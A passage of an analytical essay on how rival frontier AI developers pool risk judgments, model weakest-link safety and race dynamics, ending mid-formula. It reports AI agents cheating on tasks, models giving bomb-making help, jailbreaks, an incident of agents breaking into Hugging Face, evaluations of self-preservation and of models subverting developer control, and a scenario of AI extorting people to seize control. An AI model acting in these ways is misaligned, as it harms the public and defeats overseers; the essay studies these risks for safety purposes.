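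Bostrom and colleagues doubt that this happens in practice, mainly because people rarely start with the same prior. Two researchers who read the same test results may still disagree about whether advanced AI tends to develop dangerous goals, because they disagreed before the tests. It is also hard to make honest estimates common knowledge. A company may keep its evidence secret to protect a product, or understate a risk that could bring regulation. Each side must also believe that the other is rational, but people tend to overrate how well they allow for their own mistakes.

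Bid shading doesn't require this kind of agreement. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that agents with different priors can still learn from others' decisions to hold back, especially when everyone's information is accurate. But a developer that thinks its rivals are badly informed or too timid will learn little from their refusals and see little reason to raise its threshold.

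## Pooling many developers' risk judgments or trusting one project's

A developer can think its rivals are wrong and still agree not to act without them. Bostrom and colleagues sum up this approach as "comply in action, defy in thought". Each developer keeps its own opinion of a risky step but leaves the decision to the group, or to one member of it, which is less demanding than changing its mind. The approach also matters for whether frontier developers should merge, because a merger would give every decision to one party instead of drawing on several, as pooling does.

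The table compares five ways for a group of five judges to decide on one step. Their errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 1.

| Who decides | Harmful step (V* = −1) goes ahead | Good step (V* = +1) goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act | 57.8% | 99.99% |
| One judge | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| Majority vote | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| Average of the five estimates | 1.3% | 98.7% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 42.2% |

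At present, any developer may act, and some people in the industry are content with that. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, advises companies not to release a product unless they are confident it is safe, as ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports. That advice is sensible for a single company, but if five companies all followed it, the harmful step in the table would still go ahead more than half the time.

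### What a single judge gets right and wrong

Bostrom and colleagues describe a deliberately arbitrary rule under which only the tallest person able to take the step may decide whether to take it. The rule still lifts the curse, because the most optimistic person no longer decides unless they also happen to be the tallest.

A consolidated project works like the tallest-decides rule because one judge decides for everyone. This removes the group's bias toward action, so the judge is as likely to reject a step worth +1 as to approve one worth −1. But the judge still makes each mistake 15.9% of the time, because nobody else's judgment can correct it.

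Pooling reduces both kinds of mistake. A harmful step wins a majority only if at least three of the five judges independently overrate it. Averaging works because high and low errors partly cancel, which cuts the typical error from 1 to 0.45. Averaging does slightly better than voting because voting counts a barely favorable estimate the same as a strongly favorable one.

In the previous section's example, in which good and bad steps are equally common, a majority vote has an expected gain of 0.35, and averaging the developers' judgments has an expected gain of 0.36. Both beat a single judge (0.28) and five developers who each apply the best threshold without communicating (0.33). A judge who always knew the true value would gain 0.40.

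The head of a consolidated project might judge risk better than an ordinary developer. To match a majority vote of five ordinary developers, their errors would need to be about 54% as large as one developer's, and to match the average of the five estimates, about 45% as large. A merger could achieve this if it combined everything the five companies knew, since one good estimate based on five independent bodies of evidence is as accurate as the average of five estimates.

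The advantage is less certain to last. Once the companies had merged, their staff would probably run one set of tests and argue from the same results. The project's head could still consult five advisers, but their errors might have a correlation of, say, 0.8. Averaging their estimates would then allow the harmful step 13.8% of the time, hardly better than asking one of them.

### Condorcet's jury theorem and its limits

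The mathematical case for pooling goes back to a 1785 essay by the Marquis de Condorcet. Suppose jurors vote on a yes-or-no question, each is more likely than not to be right, and their errors are independent. Condorcet's theorem states that the majority is then more likely to be right than any one juror, and that its chance of being right approaches certainty as the jury grows. If each juror is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 68% of the time in a jury of five and about 98% in a jury of 101.

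The theorem also implies that adding jurors makes the majority less accurate when each juror is wrong more often than right. If each juror is right 40% of the time, the majority of a five-person jury is right 32% of the time, and the majority of a 101-person jury about 2%. So a large vote is dangerous when most voters share a misconception.

Even jurors who are usually right gain less from voting if they tend to be wrong together. Suppose the five judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the value used earlier for developers with overlapping information. Averaging then lets the harmful step through in about 9.8% of cases instead of 1.3%. Even with a thousand such judges, the figure would be about 7.9%, the same as with two fully independent judges. Adding one judge who uses different methods would improve the decision more than adding ten who use the same ones.

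A bias that all the judges share is worse, because no vote or average can remove it. If all five overrate the step by half a standard deviation, their average approves the harmful step 13.2% of the time. If they overrate it by a full standard deviation, the average approves it half the time, however many judges there are. With a larger shared bias, pooling makes the mistake more likely. At 1.5 standard deviations, a single judge approves the harmful step 69% of the time, while the average of five approves it 87% of the time.

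People who judge AI risk probably share some bias, because they depend on the same immature tests. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, says it is very hard to ensure that test results reveal much about behavior outside the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, adds that the results become less accurate as evaluators move from single models to groups of interacting agents. If a model behaves well in every existing test but badly in use, everyone who relies on those tests will be too optimistic about it.

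The theorem also assumes that everyone votes sincerely, but a developer that would profit from a release may not. If one of five developers always votes in favor, the majority approves the harmful step 12.1% of the time, up from 3.1% when all five are sincere. Averaging is easier to manipulate. If that developer always reports a value of +5, the average approves the step 69% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues value majority voting partly because it in effect follows the median estimate, which one extreme judge can't move far. Rivals should therefore probably use majority voting, although averaging is better among honest colleagues.

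### Who gets a vote

Bostrom and colleagues suggest a vote among the parties able to take the step. These parties are usually easy to identify, and their agreement matters most to a pooled decision. If only the best models make the step possible, the voters would currently be the four frontier developers.

Four developers can tie when they vote, so they would have to decide in advance whether a tie blocks or approves the step. If a tie blocks it, a harmful step worth −1 passes 1.4% of the time and a good one worth +1 fails 12.1% of the time. If a tie approves it, the harmful step passes 12.1% of the time and the good one fails 1.4% of the time. When the possible harm is irreversible, it is sensible to let a tie block the step.

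A vote among developers also reflects the optimism of people who chose to build frontier AI. One remedy is to include outside experts, even if they know less about the model. If five developers are all half a standard deviation too optimistic and act on the average of their judgments, they take the harmful step 13.2% of the time. Adding five outsiders who make errors twice as large but have no such bias reduces this to 6.7%. If the outsiders were as biased as the developers, adding them would make the harmful step more likely.

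There is also a moral argument for a wider vote. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a step that three agents could take and two of them favor, while almost all of the millions of people it would affect think it harmful. Counting only those three agents' views seems wrong even if they are the best informed. The paper leaves open whose views should count, and the question is hard for AI because a catastrophic mistake could affect everyone. Governments can claim to speak for the people affected, but if each developer defers to its own government, the government that views the step most favorably allows it, and the same problem arises between nations.

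### The voter who will not accept the result

Bostrom and colleagues also consider five nations that could each carry out a geoengineering project. Four agree to abide by a majority vote. The fifth wants to vote too but will go ahead with the project whatever the result.

They think it may be unfair to let the fifth nation influence the others' decisions when it won't give up any freedom itself. Excluding it might also give it a reason to commit to accepting the result. But in their model, exclusion doesn't change how often the project goes ahead. The fifth nation acts anyway if it favors the project, and if it opposes the project, at least three of the other four must be in favor for it to go ahead, whether or not the fifth nation's vote counts. Either way, a project worth −1 goes ahead 17.0% of the time, compared with 3.1% if all five accept the result and 57.8% if there is no vote.

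Four compliant parties can therefore remove most of the danger, as long as the holdout judges honestly. If the holdout is determined to act whatever the evidence, their vote won't stop it. The vote can also make holding out more attractive in a race, because a developer that ignores the result reaches the market while the others wait.

When no real vote is possible, a developer can imagine one and go ahead only if it believes that most of the parties able to take the step would approve. Bostrom and colleagues note that people tend to overestimate how many others agree with them, so an imagined vote would weaken the curse without removing it. The method works only if a developer that is more optimistic than its rivals knows that it is, which requires some idea of what they think.

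### Sharing estimates without a binding vote

If developers share their estimates but each remains free to act, the benefit depends on how much weight they give one another's estimates. Suppose each of the five sees the others' honest estimates and gives its own as much weight as the other four combined. At a true value of −1, at least one goes ahead about 12% of the time, which is slightly better than trusting a single judge. If they all gave every estimate equal weight, they would reach the same conclusion, and the figure would fall to the 1.3% that averaging achieves.

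Sharing achieves this only if the estimates are honest, concern the step that someone is about to take, and arrive before it happens. Rivalry makes each condition harder to meet. The information itself can also be dangerous, since a company that explains to its competitors exactly why a model is hazardous may teach them how to build it. Bostrom and colleagues warn that disclosure may itself be the disputed step.

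Biologists have shown that a voluntary group can meet these conditions and then bind itself. In mid-1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety together. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, which produced broad agreement on how the research should proceed. The scientists decided by consensus instead of a vote, before they resumed the work. AI developers have shared evidence but have not yet made a joint decision this way.

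### Rivals testing each other's models

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their internal safety tests on each other's models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's half. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models for willingness to help with misuse, excessive agreeableness and attempts to preserve themselves, among other things. An AI agent built on Claude held thousands of simulated conversations with the models, and another copy of Claude scored the results.

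Anthropic and OpenAI each found strengths and weaknesses in the other's models. Anthropic's evaluators judged OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well aligned as Anthropic's own models. They were more worried by GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which in simulated settings gave detailed help with bombs and with planning terrorist attacks, often after a simple direct request. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*, OpenAI found that Claude models respected the priority of different instructions well but were less good at resisting jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards.

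Bowman and colleagues say they learned about limitations in their own models from OpenAI's results. They also argue that no single team can explore every useful way of testing for bad behavior. Condorcet's theorem implies a similar benefit from pooling independent judgments. But Anthropic's agent and scorer were based on Claude, so its assessment of OpenAI's models could reflect Anthropic's own blind spots.

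The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic had little to do with any pending decision, because both companies tested models already on sale. They used the ordinary developer interface, though each relaxed some outside safety filters for the other. Anthropic could not use tests that required a model's private reasoning. The companies exchanged results before publishing them in August, but neither gave the other a say over a future release. Trust between the companies was also limited. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* notes that Anthropic had barred OpenAI from its tools earlier that month over an alleged breach of its terms of service.

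The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is a more permanent channel. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. Its members have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models. That could bring a developer's risk estimate closer to its rivals', but the forum doesn't vote on members' training runs or releases.

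### What government institutes can see

A government institute that tests several companies' models can compare them without asking rivals to trust one another. Leading developers agreed in 2023 to give the British institute access to their models. OpenAI and Anthropic made a similar agreement with its American counterpart in August 2024, covering models before and after release.

These agreements were voluntary, and companies carried them out unevenly. According to Haven (2024), *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit*, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had kept the British pledge by June 2024, but it was unclear whether OpenAI had shared any model before launch. Access later improved; according to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), British testers worked with OpenAI every week from May 2025 on safeguards against biological misuse and could use tools unavailable to the public.

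Haven also asks what happens if an institute finds a problem. The agreements gave no clear answer, and a company could release a model despite an institute's warning. The British and American institutes exchanged test results in 2024, a modest form of pooling between governments, but neither country's developers had to accept the other country's conclusions.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Amodei promised in an essay about slowing AI development that outside evaluators would work inside Anthropic, and Altman promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators "employee-like access." Later that month, executives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord that includes a pledge to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* points out that the one-page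 accord doesn't explain how to conduct the reviews.

Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic promises the evaluators access comparable to an employee's, so that they can watch models develop during training, follow release decisions and question staff. This would let outsiders form a judgment before Anthropic takes a step, which the 2025 exchange did not do. Anthropic says it remains responsible for the safety of its models, and it still makes the final decision with the evaluators' input.

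Anthropic pays Accenture for its work, which could make Accenture reluctant to report bad news. Anthropic thinks pooled or government money should eventually replace this arrangement, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. In a letter published on the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers asked for stricter conditions, including that evaluators have no other significant business with frontier AI companies and accept no payment that depends on their findings.

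OpenAI announced its own program on 16 November, with four assessors. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their developers' control and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The nonprofit Transluce will check the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study models' internal workings during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

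These are serious organizations with access to material that outsiders rarely see, but the terms fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. The AI safety researcher Sydney Von Arx told Boise State Public Radio that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

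The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the program but observes that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. That omission matters more for joint decisions than the lack of access to Slack. If several developers agreed to hold back a dangerous model, each would want someone inside the others' offices to confirm that they were doing so, and an assessor who studies only one training run couldn't confirm it.

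An earlier investigation shows how dependence on access can affect an evaluator's judgment. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, researchers from METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI. They ended up spending six days there over three visits, and received a more complete set of records only on the last one. According to Reuters, they stood by their findings and said that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they acknowledged that concern about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report. If every evaluator has the same reason to be tactful, their assessments will lean the same way, and adding evaluators won't correct the bias.

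Rivals can learn only from what evaluators are free to tell them. Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Its complete findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so they may help OpenAI decide but won't help Anthropic or Google judge a similar model of their own. Apollo can publish unfavorable findings and explain how redactions affect them, but it can use employees' statements only if OpenAI formally confirms them or Apollo can establish them independently.

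Evaluators who worked at several companies could pass some of this knowledge from one to another without revealing trade secrets, for instance by warning that a kind of failure seen at one developer is worth testing for at another. Anthropic says its arrangement with Accenture is not exclusive and that Accenture will work with other developers. But the companies fear that evaluators will take proprietary information to competitors. Reuters reports that one safeguard under discussion would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would protect each company's secrets, but it would keep any one evaluator from seeing two developers' plans for the same risky step.

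## When the least careful developer sets the level of safety

Developers that pool their judgments may agree on every release, yet some may still protect their models less carefully than others. One may secure its model's weights well while another leaves its own easy to steal. Whether the first developer's care makes up for the second's neglect depends on how their efforts combine.

The economist Jack Hirshleifer studied this question for public goods, which benefit everyone in a group regardless of who pays for them. Economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what the members contribute. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, added two other rules. If x₁ to xN are the members' contributions and X is the amount that everyone gets, the three rules are:

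- Sum: X = x₁ + x₂ + ... + xN. Donations to a fund add up this way.
- Minimum, or weakest-link: X is the smallest contribution. If landowners each maintain one stretch of a sea wall, the sea comes in at the lowest stretch.
- Maximum, or best-shot: X is the largest contribution. If several laboratories look for a vaccine, the best one they find can protect everybody.

Under the sum rule, a member who contributes one more unit supplies all of it but gets only part of the benefit, so each has a reason to leave the work to others. Under the minimum rule, others can't make up for a member who does less. If one landowner lets the lowest stretch of wall sink by a foot, everyone loses a foot of protection, however high the neighbors build. Hirshleifer finds that groups therefore fall short by much less than under the sum rule. He suggests that this is why people behave so unselfishly in disasters,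 when a community's survival may depend on each person doing their duty. Groups do worst under the maximum rule, because each member hopes that somebody else will make the decisive effort. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested these predictions on players who moved one after another, and the results strongly confirmed them.

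Under the minimum rule, nobody gains by doing more than the member who does least. When members differ, whoever cares least about the danger, or finds precautions most expensive, therefore sets the level for all. The others may then get more protection by paying for that member's precautions than by adding to their own.

### Which AI risks follow which rule

Theft of model weights comes close to the minimum rule. A thief who would be satisfied with any of four frontier models will probably try the one with the weakest protection, so the other three developers' security makes little difference. This holds only while the models are about equally capable. If the best-guarded model is much more capable than the rest, a determined thief may try to steal it despite the extra difficulty.

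Misuse works similarly, because a person whom one developer's model refuses can ask another's. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, compares four leading models' safeguards against requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Under identical conditions, only two models' safeguards held. FAR.AI concludes that frontier AI is only as safe as its weakest model, and proposes a minimum standard that consists entirely of defenses some developers already use. Under the minimum rule, such a standard is a sensible place to spend effort, since a careful developer would protect the public better by giving its safeguards to the laxest rival than by improving them further. But the least guarded model matters only for tasks it can do, so the weakest link may be one company for a simple request and another for a hard one.

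Loss of control follows neither rule exactly, because each system adds a separate chance of an accident. Any developer can lose control of its own system, however careful the others are.

Finding and fixing flaws in widely used software depends mostly on total effort, since every flaw that any developer's model finds can be one fewer for attackers. Research on controlling AI may depend instead on the best single effort. If one company discovers and publishes a dependable way to check whether a model has the goals its makers intended, every other company can use it. Having ten developers then helps, because any of them might make the discovery. But Hirshleifer's result for the maximum rule suggests that each developer may leave this research to the others. The one that succeeds may also prefer to keep a valuable discovery secret.

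### How separate chances of an accident add up

Suppose developer 1 has a probability r₁ of causing a catastrophe, developer 2 has a probability r₂, and so on up to developer N. If the accidents are independent, the probability R of at least one is

R = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)...(1 − rN)

This resembles the formula for the unilateralist's curse, but here nobody has to misjudge anything. All the developers may know their own risks exactly.

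The table covers ten hypothetical developers, nine with a 1% risk each and one with a 10% risk. It compares their accumulated risk with the risk if only the riskiest developer counted, as in a true weakest-link case.

| Developers' risks | Accumulated risk | Risk if only the riskiest counts |
|---|---|---|
| Nine at 1%, one at 10% | 17.8% | 10% |
| Nine at 0.5%, one at 10% | 14.0% | 10% |
| All ten at 1% | 9.6% | 1% |

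Bringing the worst developer up to the standard of the others removes almost half of the accumulated risk, but the remainder is still nearly ten times the risk of any one developer. If the careful developers instead halve their own risks, the total falls by almost four percentage points, whereas under the weakest-link rule it would not fall at all. Taking a percentage point off a careful developer's risk helps almost as much as taking one off the careless developer's. The careless developer deserves more attention mainly because it has more risk to remove, and removing it is probably easier.

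If the ten developers merged and built one system, the risk of an accident would be 1% under the careful developers' standards and 10% under the careless one's. Even 10% is lower than the 17.8% risk from ten separate developers, but it is slightly higher than the risk if all ten stayed separate and met the 1% standard. With four developers, three at 1% and one at 10%, the accumulated risk is 12.7%, so a merger on the careless developer's terms would lower it only slightly, to 10%. Holding all four to the 1% standard would lower it to 3.9%.

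The single project's advantage also depends on how many systems it builds. Ten systems that each carry an independent 1% risk of an accident give a 9.6% chance of at least one accident, whether ten companies train them or one does. To reduce the chance of an accident, a government could limit the number of dangerous training runs without merging the developers, but it would need a way to stop those it had told to wait from training anyway.

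### The urn argument

A critic of the research group Forethought has used this reasoning to argue for centralizing AGI development. Forethought had analyzed whether a single AGI project would be better than several, and the critic replied that the analysis left out the number of gambles. The argument draws on Bostrom, who compared inventing new technologies to drawing balls from an urn that may contain one capable of destroying civilization. On this view, building an AGI is a draw from an urn of possible systems. Some of those systems are aligned, meaning that they have the goals their makers intended, and some are not, so more projects mean more chances to draw an unaligned one.

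Extra draws also produce more aligned systems, which might protect people from a misaligned one. The critic doubts that they could, because destroying is easier than protecting. People die easily, and an AI might gain control by extorting only a few of them. The critic therefore thinks an aligned system that arrived three months before a misaligned one would add little safety. The critic would prefer a single, tightly controlled project that draws rarely, inspects each system carefully and uses the aligned ones for research that improves the odds of the next draw.

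The critic distinguishes this from the unilateralist's curse because it can happen even when no developer underestimates the risk. If four projects each correctly estimate their own risk at 5%, the accumulated risk is still 18.5%.

The same critic applies the argument to theft. Suppose hackers have a 50% chance of stealing the weights from a single project. If there are three projects, the hackers have to divide their efforts, which might cut their chance against each to 33%. They would still have a 70% chance of stealing the weights from at least one. The critic admits to making these numbers up, and the conclusion depends on them. If dividing their efforts cut the hackers' chance against each project below about 21%, three projects would be safer than one.

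These totals assume that the projects fail independently, which is the argument's weak point. AI developers use similar training methods, so their systems may fail for the same reason. If the only risk to the four projects is a 5% chance that their shared method is fatally flawed, they all fail together or not at all, and the total risk is 5%. If half of each project's 5% risk comes from the shared method and half from its own mistakes, the total is about 12%.

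More generally, the total risk can't be lower than the riskiest developer's risk or higher than the sum of everyone's risks. For the ten developers in the table, the range is 10% to 19%. The total is 10% if the careful developers' systems fail only when the careless one's fails too, which is the case the weakest-link rule describes.

Draws can also affect one another over time. One of the analysis's authors replied that a single responsible developer could change everyone's odds by sharing a solution to the alignment problem, by producing strong evidence that ordinary training leads to power-seeking systems, or by showing that careful development can be commercially viable. The critic estimated the chance that each development would meaningfully change the risk of catastrophe, if it happened, at 75%, 30% and 20% respectively. The critic was more pessimistic about whether companies would share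 valuable secrets with their competitors, and thought that evidence of danger would mostly help by persuading a government to centralize development anyway.

The author conceded that the balance could reverse once AI systems can design weapons that could end the world. This is probably the two sides' real disagreement. A bad draw can serve as a warning as long as it is survivable. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was far from a catastrophe, and other developers could learn from the published investigation. Nobody can learn from a draw that ends in catastrophe, so the argument for few draws becomes stronger as the systems become more capable, and also if rivalry makes each draw riskier.

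### Why people may settle for the lowest level of care

Hirshleifer's result suggests that a group facing a weakest-link risk should be able to protect itself, because everyone gains if everyone is careful. But each member has to trust all the others. *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports the best-known experiments on this problem. Groups of 14 to 16 people played ten rounds, and in each round every player chose a level of effort from 1 to 7. A player received 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest choice in the group, minus 10 cents times their own choice. Each player therefore earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1, but a player who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned only 10 cents.

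Nobody in this game could profit from another player's low effort, and all of them would have done best if everyone had chosen 7. But the lowest choice in each of the seven large groups fell to 1 within a few rounds, and by the tenth round 72% of the players were choosing 1. By contrast, 12 of the 14 pairs who stayed together reached the highest level.

Larger groups require more confidence in each player, which helps explain the difference. If a player can choose only 7 or 1, choosing 7 is worthwhile on average when there is at least a 50% chance that everyone else will choose it too. With one partner, the player needs to be only 50% sure that the partner will choose 7. With fifteen others who choose independently, the player must be about 95% sure of each. In a group of four, the current number of frontier developers, the figure is 79%.

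Crawford (1997) points out in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games* that the players were uncertain only about one another's choices. AI developers also don't know what precautions cost their rivals. In *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, Barbieri and Malueg analyze a weakest-link game in which players know their own costs but not one another's. The game has several possible equilibria, and even the best is inefficient.

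Researchers later found ways to raise effort again. Players coordinate more often when failure costs them more, and letting them exchange messages before they choose often helps. The economist Roberto Weber found that large groups could sustain high effort if they started as pairs, grew slowly, and added newcomers who knew the group's record. Economists disagree about how far such results generalize. Colin Camerer concluded in 2003 that coordination failure is common, while others who reviewed the experiments thought it was more likely the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it.

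Leadership and rules can help too. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) covers goods shared between countries, including "weaker-link" goods, for which the smallest contribution matters most but larger ones still help. It shows that countries can set up self-enforcing arrangements that leave them all better off than if each acted separately.

AI developers have some of these advantages, since only four are at the frontier, and those four already talk to one another and face very high stakes. Requiring newcomers to meet the group's standard before they join, for instance to get a license, would resemble Weber's slow growth. But the experiments leave out the advantage a company can gain by being less careful than its rivals. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) treats an AI catastrophe as a weakest-link case and finds that competition considerably weakens Hirshleifer's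 hopeful result.

### How unequal developers' safety practices are

The broadest comparison of developers is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and protection for whistleblowers. They used public documents available by 3 June and a survey, which five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew, and the institute averaged their grades. A score of 4.0 is an A and zero is an F. The table also shows scores from the previous edition (2025).

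| Developer | December 2025 | July 2026 | Grade in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D− |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | not rated | 0.33 | F |

The top three developers' scores hardly changed, while four of the five others that appear in both editions scored lower. The lowest scores matter more than the average for a weakest-link risk, and they fell. If only the most capable models create the risk, the relevant gap is between Anthropic and Meta, and it narrowed slightly.

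The index's best grade for existential safety, which covers plans and research for controlling very advanced AI, was D+, and six of the nine companies received an F. The worked example assumed that a merged project could adopt a standard under which the risk is 1%. But according to the experts, no company yet has a credible plan for controlling such systems, so adopting the best existing standard might not help much with loss of control. It would help more with risk assessment or information sharing, where the leaders are well ahead of the rest.

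The scores are judgments about what companies disclose, and the institute says it can't independently verify their claims. A secretive company may be more careful than its grade suggests, and one that writes good policies may not follow them. The experts decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. Some indicators also reward cooperation or agreement with a particular policy, since companies get credit for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing a 2025 call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. The July edition added indicators on safety incidents and military use, so part of the change since December may come from these additions. Mistral, which came last and publishes the weights of its models, objected that the framework doesn't suit its way of developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI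 Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

Testing the models directly avoids selective disclosure. The security company Gray Swan runs one of the largest sets of tests, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which launched in December 2026. It has 17 benchmarks and covers 78 models, and Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. One benchmark measures how often an AI agent cheats to complete ordinary tasks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

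Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in only 8.0% of runs. Two other Gemini 4 models were the best of all at resisting instructions that attackers hide in the material a model reads. Fifteen attacks succeeded against them less than 3% of the time, compared with 94.3% for an open-weight model from Nvidia. These results don't support calling Google the weakest link, because a company can be among the most careful about one risk and still offer a model that does badly on another. Where the minimum rule applies, the weakest model that an attacker can use sets the level of safety, even if its developer has a good overall grade.

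These tests have limits. The cheating benchmark covers 25 scenarios, and a low cheating rate doesn't rule out rarer and more serious misbehavior. Gray Swan mainly measures safeguards against chemical and biological misuse by the chance that they break within one attempt, but the tracker's results also show that they weaken under sustained pressure. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls what it publishes. It developed twelve new benchmarks with Nvidia, but Nvidia's own model did poorly, which is some evidence against favoritism.

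Artificial Analysis, the company behind the capability index, began ranking safety in the same week. Its *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes an index that combines five evaluations. A model scores higher by refusing harmful requests, including ones that use common tricks to get around its safeguards, and by answering harmless requests on the same subjects. Refusals count for more, but a model can't top the ranking by refusing everything. To imitate a motivated attacker, Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models on its own machines without additional safety filters. The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, and it measures refusals, so it doesn't show whether a company could keep control of a system with dangerous goals.

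Theft of model weights is the risk that best fits the minimum rule, and the one outsiders know least about. The Future of Life Institute could not grade companies on what they spend to protect their weights, because companies rarely disclose it. Secrecy about particular defenses is reasonable, since a thief could use the details, but it also keeps a developer with excellent security from knowing whether a rival's neglect has made its own spending pointless.

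## How competition pulls careful developers toward the least careful

A developer can judge a risk soundly and know how to guard against it, yet still take less care because more care would mean losing the lead. Researchers have built formal models of this pressure since at least 2013. In these models, rivals generally take more risk than a single developer would, but the results differ on whether four rivals are more dangerous than two and whether a worse catastrophe makes companies more careful. The models' numbers come from assumptions, not from records of how AI companies behave.

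### A race that rewards cutting corners

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that many later ones build on. In it, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a level of precautions, s, between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). A team's score is its capability minus its precautions, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability equal to the winning team's s and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losing teams took.

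A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. The number e measures enmity. At e = 0, teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all teams settle on the same precautions:

s = μ / (e · n)

"Racing to the Precipice" models a race in which teams can gain speed by skipping precautions. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each takes a share of the possible precautions equal to μ/(en), or complete precautions if this is more than 1. Here n is the number of teams, e is how bad they consider a rival's win, from 0 (no worse than their own win) to 1 (as bad as a disaster), and μ is how much capability matters relative to skipping precautions. If e is 1 and μ is 2, differences in capability can matter twice as much as dropping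 every precaution. Two teams would then take complete precautions and avoid disaster. Four teams would each take half of the possible precautions and face a 50% chance of disaster.

Having more teams gives each one more reason to cut its precautions. A small cut raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has, but it does harm only if that team wins, which is less likely with more rivals. Enmity between teams enters the formula in the same way as the number of teams, so halving enmity does as much good as halving the number of teams.

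This race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about capabilities. With the same four teams, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 60% if each team knows its own capability, and to 61% if everyone knows everyone's. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

In one case, Armstrong and colleagues find that extra teams reduce the risk of disaster. If teams know only their own capability, and capability matters much more than corner-cutting, only weak teams take risks, and the best of many teams is rarely weak. With enmity between teams (e) at 0.5 and the relative importance of capability (μ) at 5, the chance of disaster is 3.0% for two teams and 1.3% for five.

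### Why everyone ends up at the same level

Polborn assumes a different source of danger. Every player brings a version of the technology to market, and the least restrained version sets the risk for all. Each player chooses x, the freedom it allows its technology. A catastrophe follows if the highest x in the group, written m, passes a threshold that nobody knows. The probability of this is F(m). If there is no catastrophe, the players compete for a prize. The payoff of a player that chooses x is

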